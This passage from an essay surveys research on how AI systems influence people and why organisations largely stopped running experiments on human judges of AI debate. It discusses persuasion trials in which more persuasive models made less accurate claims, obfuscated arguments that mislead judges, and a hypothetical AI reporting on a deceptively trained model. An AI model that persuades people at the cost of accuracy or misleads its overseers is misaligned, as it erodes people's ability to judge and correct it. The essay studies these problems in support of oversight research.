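The AI Security Institute (AISI) has the clearest example of a team built around experiments on people. According to a 2026 job notice, its Human Influence team studies when and why AI systems change people's attitudes and behaviour. The team combines cognitive and behavioural science with machine learning, and runs many randomised trials. Its topics include persuasion, manipulation, advice and relationships with chatbots. The notice advertised six-month posts suited to recent master's graduates and early doctoral students, so the posts are also a way into the field.

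The institute calls one of the team's projects, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study ever of how persuasive conversational AI can be. The researchers had 76,977 people each talk to one of 19 language models about political issues, 707 in all, and measured how much their opinions changed. Training a model to persuade increased its effect on opinions by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate.

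Several organisations now study emotional reliance. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 people. They randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text or by voice, and to have different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day reported being lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more.

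*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, by Kirk and Summerfield at AISI, argues that developers of increasingly personal AI systems have to balance a user's immediate wellbeing against long-term independence and relationships with other people. The paper is conceptual, but AISI's Human Influence team has also followed people over time to see how humanlike AI encourages them to form relationships with it.

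Andrea Vallone led OpenAI's safety research on how ChatGPT responds to users in distress, then left for Anthropic, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*.

### Work, learning and group decisions

Economists have found work at AI companies partly because the companies have so much data on how people use their products. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to sort more than a million conversations without anybody reading them. They found that by mid-2025, more than 70% of messages had nothing to do with paid work. Tom Cunningham, one of OpenAI's economists, left in September 2025. TechBriefly reports that his farewell message described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and promoting the company.

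OpenAI's other posts for social scientists span several fields. Its 2024 job notice *Policy Research Scientist, Geopolitics* describes a policy team with backgrounds in law, philosophy, economics and political science. James Donovan leads research at OpenAI on how using AI affects learning and thinking, according to the ASU+GSV Summit's *James Donovan*. OpenAI's 2026 notice *People Research Scientist* listed expertise in research design, measurement and experiments, much as the 2019 notice had, but the job was in human resources, studying OpenAI's own staff programmes.

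Anthropic has run a small randomised experiment on learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code.

Psychologists at Google DeepMind have studied how groups reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a language model as a mediator in experiments with 5,734 people. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. The model drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support, the members criticised it, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators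 56% of the time. Tessler had been one of Ouyang's co-authors on the experiment-design software, and Summerfield, now a research director at AISI, also worked on the study.

### Who studies people as supervisors

The closest successor to OpenAI's 2019 notice was DeepMind's 2022 advertisement for a cognitive scientist to do research on its Scalable Alignment team, where Irving then worked. The job was to lead experiments involving only people, or to design the human side of experiments that also used AI, and it did not require knowledge of machine learning. The team wrote in a companion notice, *Research Scientist, Machine Learning, Scalable Alignment*, that its uncertainties "are about humans, not just ML." More recently, Google DeepMind has recruited for its AGI safety team under a single general title, "member of technical staff."

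Anthropic also had an oversight programme that relied on people. In the 2023 talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the speaker presented human-moderated debate between AI systems as the main item on the agenda. The hope was that for every answer people relied on, somebody would at some point have fully understood why it was correct. But the debate experiment the company published in autumn 2023 had no human judges.

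The AI Security Institute (AISI) now lists a Human Influence team beside its Alignment and Control teams, which study whether AI systems behave as intended and how to oversee them if they do not. It also funds outside cognitive scientists to study human supervision, and behavioural scientists work alongside virologists on its chemical and biological risks team. AISI reports more than 100 technical staff but does not give their disciplines. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not appear to publish figures for social scientists either, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of these organisations' social scientists work on oversight. Companies may also do unpublished research on their own raters.

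Smaller organisations have done some of the most relevant work. Gabriel Recchia, who led the experiments on people checking a usually correct AI system, trained in cognitive science and runs Modulo Research. The PIBBSS fellowship (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) brings researchers from fields such as psychology, biology and economics into AI safety. It has mainly attracted people interested in theory, who use ideas from their own fields to think about AI systems, so it does not directly supply experimenters for studies of judges.

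METR, the non-profit Barnes founded, has also run an experiment on people. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 programmers 246 real tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. The slowdown is out of date because AI tools have improved so much since then, but the programmers' misjudgement of their own experience is still a reason for caution about relying on users' impressions of an AI system.

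### What one kind of study can offer the other

Studies of how AI affects people measure a change in the person, such as a new opinion or a lower quiz score, while studies of supervision measure whether the person judges the AI system's work correctly. Both can use the same participants and nearly the same conversations. Suppose one chatbot moves people ten points towards a true claim and another moves them ten points towards a false one. The chatbots are equally effective in a persuasion study, but in a debate study the first has helped the judge and the second has misled them.

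| Subject | What researchers usually measure | What oversight researchers could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Which answer people prefer, and how often they agree | Where raters disagree, though not which errors they share |
| Persuasion | How far opinions move | Which tactics a trained debater would probably discover |
| Emotional reliance | Loneliness, dependence and time spent | Whether attachment to a system makes people less willing to doubt it |
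| Economic effects | Tasks, time and output | Which work people hand over, and so need to check |
| Group deliberation | Support for a shared statement | How to combine views on questions with no agreed answer |
| Model character | Whether a model shows the intended values and manner | Whether a model's tone affects how much people trust it |

Persuasion research has the most to offer. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models became less accurate as they became more persuasive, which is what critics of human feedback training would expect when a single adviser tries to win approval. Khan and colleagues had found that language-model judges also became less accurate as the consultant advising them became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. The persuasion experiments cannot show whether debate would have the same effect on people, because each participant talked to only one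 model.

In the programming experiment, the skill that suffered most among people who learned with an AI assistant was finding errors, which supervisors of AI-written code have to do. If this result holds up with more than 52 people, using AI could gradually make supervisors worse at checking its work. The experiment supports this concern only indirectly, because Shen and Tamkin did not ask participants to review an AI system's work.

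Researchers could turn a persuasion experiment into an oversight experiment by using claims with known answers and letting a second model reply to the first for a randomly chosen half of the participants. The sample sizes are already large enough. Almost 1,500 verdicts per condition are enough to detect a five-point improvement in accuracy, so an experiment with 76,977 people giving one verdict each could compare about 50 versions of debate.

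## Why the call was only partly answered

By 2025, AI organisations could run experiments with tens of thousands of people, but few had published much about how people judge arguments between AI systems. None appears to have explained why. The dates of hires, departures and papers are on record, but most of the reasons for them have to be inferred. Seven explanations are plausible, and they lead to different predictions.

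| Explanation | What should have happened if it was the main cause |
|---|---|
| Few posts ever existed | Organisations made one or two hires and left few vacancies unfilled |
| Key people moved | Work stopped where they left and restarted where they arrived |
| Language models learned to debate | Human debaters disappeared, but human judges stayed |
| Human data is slow and costly | Researchers replaced people wherever a model could do the same job |
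| Early results were ambiguous | Interest fell after unclear results and recovered after clear ones |
| Companies treated human judgement as labelling they could buy | Companies bought many ratings but published little research on raters |
| Training shifted to tasks with automatic checks | Interest fell from about 2024 |

The best explanation differs by period. The loss of a few people and disappointment with debate itself best explain why OpenAI's experiments had ended by 2021. Later debate research used so few people most plausibly because language-model judges were fast and cheap.

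### Vael Gates's account of the jobs

Vael Gates, who closely fitted the description, gives the fullest account of the jobs. Gates had a doctorate in computational cognitive science, had run an experiment with thousands of participants and had worked with computer scientists at Berkeley. Gates had also tried to recruit others with a post called *Seeking social science students / collaborators interested in AI existential risks*.

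In July 2022, after several years of asking what social scientists should do about AI risk, Gates concluded that people had read too much into Irving and Askell's title. Gates thought it referred to zero to two openings a year for highly quantitative researchers. OpenAI and Ought were hiring for such work in 2019, and DeepMind had one post in 2022.

An applicant for the DeepMind post told Gates that the early interviews covered neural networks, coding and algorithms, with no questions about research on people, although the advertisement had said that applicants needed no machine learning experience. This is a single second-hand account, but it suggests that the real requirements were narrower than the advertised ones.

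Askell's 2018 talk fits Gates's narrow reading, but OpenAI's announcement of *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* invited applicants from many fields. Gates was more accurate about how many people organisations would hire than about what Irving and Askell had asked for.

Gates also raised the possibility that qualified people may not want the work. Experiments in which people imitate AI systems as closely as possible did not sound like fun to Gates, who had gone into psychology to understand people. Gates advised social scientists to do technical safety research if they had the skills for it. Gates's other suggestions were surveying AI researchers, working in AI policy or operations, and, Gates's favourite, recruiting and teaching people who might work on AI safety.

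Most of the critical replies argued for a larger role for social scientists, but in other kinds of work. One reader thought that AI safety could absorb 5,000 or more of them over 30 years, many in universities and governments. Another, who had worked on AI safety projects for the UK government, had found sociologists extremely useful but could not say whether technical research needed them. A third argued that an economist could answer some questions about AI governance much faster than a generalist could. These claims could all be true even if there were no more than two jobs a year for people who run experiments on judges.

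The criticism Gates liked best was that the post confused the number of jobs with the need for the work. This criticism also weakens the explanation that there were too few jobs. Organisations decided how many jobs to create, so the shortage itself needs explaining.

How much of the call went unanswered also depends on how broadly one reads it. A social scientist commenting on *OpenAI on why we need social scientists*, a LessWrong post linking to the paper, agreed with the title but doubted that the proposal was social science yet. The commenter objected that Irving and Askell treated human values as common to the whole species, an idea that anthropologists and sociologists mostly reject, and that the research might produce a misleading average across cultures. *The Elephant in the Room* (2024) proposes treating alignment itself as a social science problem, which would take far more than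 the handful of hires that would have met the need Gates described.

### Why OpenAI's experiments had ended by 2021

In *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast published two weeks after the call, Irving said that nobody on the debate project had run this kind of experiment on people before. The project therefore depended on whoever joined it, and Barnes and colleagues list only four main researchers. In April 2021, Barnes told AXRP that she was no longer working on debate and that Christiano had left OpenAI to start a research organisation. Irving had gone to DeepMind, and Ouyang moved to preference data.

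If the work stalled because key people left, it should have restarted where they went. To some extent this happened with Irving. DeepMind advertised for a cognitive scientist while he worked there, and AISI began funding cognitive science while he was its Chief Scientist, through a programme that had grown to £30 million by June 2026. But researchers at New York University and elsewhere began testing human judges without the OpenAI team, so the idea did not depend on the original four.

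The results probably mattered too. Barnes told AXRP that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what she had done. She divided the failures into those a new rule could fix and those that needed a completely different approach. Obfuscated arguments were in the second group, and she said they made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping." Christiano was already working on other methods. The team's best-known finding therefore led towards theoretical work and gave OpenAI little reason to hire more people to study judges.

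Clearer results did not reverse this. In early 2024, Khan and colleagues found a ten-point advantage for debate with human judges, but within months Kenton and colleagues ran a larger study with no human judges.

Irving has a different complaint about the later research. In comments on debate theory, he wrote that the experiments after OpenAI's lacked the statistical power to detect obfuscated arguments, so too little research had gone into the details. He also thought Barnes had held her experiments to a higher standard for success than some of the later ones met. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he again credited the human experiments with revealing the problem of obfuscated arguments, and said it still had no good solution.

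### After language models could debate

Irving and Askell had always meant human debaters to be temporary. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* compares using them to "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine that hasn't been built yet, except that here the participants would know a person was playing the part. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that once AI systems could debate, researchers could test whether debate worked with two of them and a human judge.

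Anthropic's 2023 programme, described in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, kept to that plan, but the company's debate experiment that autumn used a language-model judge. Better models explain why researchers stopped using human debaters, but not, by themselves, why they stopped using human judges. Nor do they explain why Barnes had stopped by April 2021, when language models could not yet hold a realistic debate.

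Money and time explain the loss of human judges better, and Kenton and colleagues gave both as reasons. The sums were small, though. At the $20 an hour that Bowman and colleagues paid their participants, a thousand hours of judging would cost about $20,000, not counting recruitment and staff time. Resolution, an alignment organisation that Irving helped to found in 2026, reported funding 8,000 times as large in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Delay was probably the bigger obstacle, since Khan and colleagues' judges spent five weeks on practice alone.

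AISI's persuasion research supports this interpretation. Its researchers paid for nearly 77,000 participants because they wanted to measure changes in people's opinions, which they could not get from a model. In debate research, a model seemed able to replace the human judge. This is an inference from what the researchers did, but it explains why organisations that could afford human participants used so many in persuasion research and so few in debate research.

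### Bought judgements and automatic checks

Companies do pay for human data. Irving told 80,000 Hours that they notice gaps in their training data from the way people use their models, then generate or buy the missing data. Barnes had given AXRP a technical reason why they might need only limited human judgement, which is that a model can learn to imitate the judges. A company that thinks this way may collect more judgements when the model's imitation gets worse, but may never ask whether the people being imitated are right.

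None of this proves that companies saw human judgement as mere labelling. Irving was describing companies he no longer worked for, and his comments were mostly about training data in general, not ratings. Companies may also study their raters without publishing the results. This explanation is the hardest of the seven for outsiders to test.

Automatic checks became important too late to have started the decline. Companies train "reasoning" models heavily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and Irving dates the period of these models from OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. By then, Radhakrishnan had already run experiments without human judges, as had Kenton and colleagues. Irving believes, without being certain, that companies have models criticise their own work on tasks that a computer cannot check. He expects this method to break down eventually.

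The shift may still help explain why people have not returned to this research, and Irving's own career is an example. In June 2026 he and other members of AISI's alignment team launched Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies the theory of how neural networks learn. They plan to automate much of their research and favour theory partly because a computer can check a proof. To show how well AI now does mathematics, they cite the recent disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

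Resolution's first research areas are learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, the personas that models adopt, the theory of agents, and philosophy. The list does not include experiments on people. Its launch post advertised for researchers, engineers, and operations and security staff. Irving told 80,000 Hours that his team at AISI had tried to build up the field, and that Resolution was pivoting "more to the machines." He has not withdrawn the 2019 argument, but his own organisation is taking a different approach. Askell does not appear to have revisited the argument in public.

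### Whether the field was right to wait

There is a good case for fixing the rules of debate before studying the people who judge it. An obfuscated argument can defeat even a perfect judge, so better judges would not have made debate work in 2020. Theorists published a partial remedy in 2025, and AISI began funding research on human judgement the same year.

Today's AI debaters may also be poorly suited to such experiments. Irving told 80,000 Hours that debates between models break down after a few turns, whereas people can argue for hours and make hundreds of points. A study of how people judge short, weak debates may reveal little about how they would judge long, strong ones. Other people may solve part of the problem anyway. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that many kinds of profitable automation are held back because AI's work is hard to evaluate,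 so a great deal of effort will probably go into overcoming this.

These are good reasons to give up human debaters and to postpone large trials of rules that might soon change, but much weaker reasons to stop studying judges. For example, researchers could have tested at any time since 2019 whether people who judge arguments well in one subject also do so in another, because the answer does not depend on how well AI systems debate. Waiting also leaves less time for slow research, and Irving thinks AI far more capable than people will most likely arrive within two or three years. Carlsmith adds that the commercial solutions might come too late, and that alignment research may be harder to evaluate than the work companies most want to automate.

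The main reply to those who would rely on models and automatic checks is that some tasks are fuzzy. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* uses this term for tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which experts may disagree. Suppose an AI system trains a small model to deceive people and reports that a new safety test detected the deception. A computer can check the code and statistics, but somebody still has to decide how much to infer from the result about a far more capable model that nobody trained to deceive. A debate could divide that question into smaller ones, but some of those would be fuzzy too, and current oversight methods assume that one person can answer each of them correctly.

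Combining the evidence is just as hard to automate. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong is 10%. The right figure depends on how much the papers have in common, which can't be determined with a proof checker.

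In an October 2025 talk, published as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Irving said that machine learning researchers strongly want to automate human feedback away, "but humans are still there." Researchers still check samples of the data and the models' answers, and their biases affect what they accept. Irving has named one bias that matters particularly when AI systems do safety research: "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work."

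Social scientists may not be able to correct such biases. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which Irving co-wrote, predicts that choosing and training better judges, improving their tools and organising their discussions will probably not be enough, because human judgement is fundamentally limited. But it also proposes testing how far these measures help. Non-experts would work with AI systems on tasks that an expert can mark, or on finished research projects whose results the systems have never seen, and experimenters would vary how the teams divide and review the work. Someone experienced in running experiments on people would have to design those studies.
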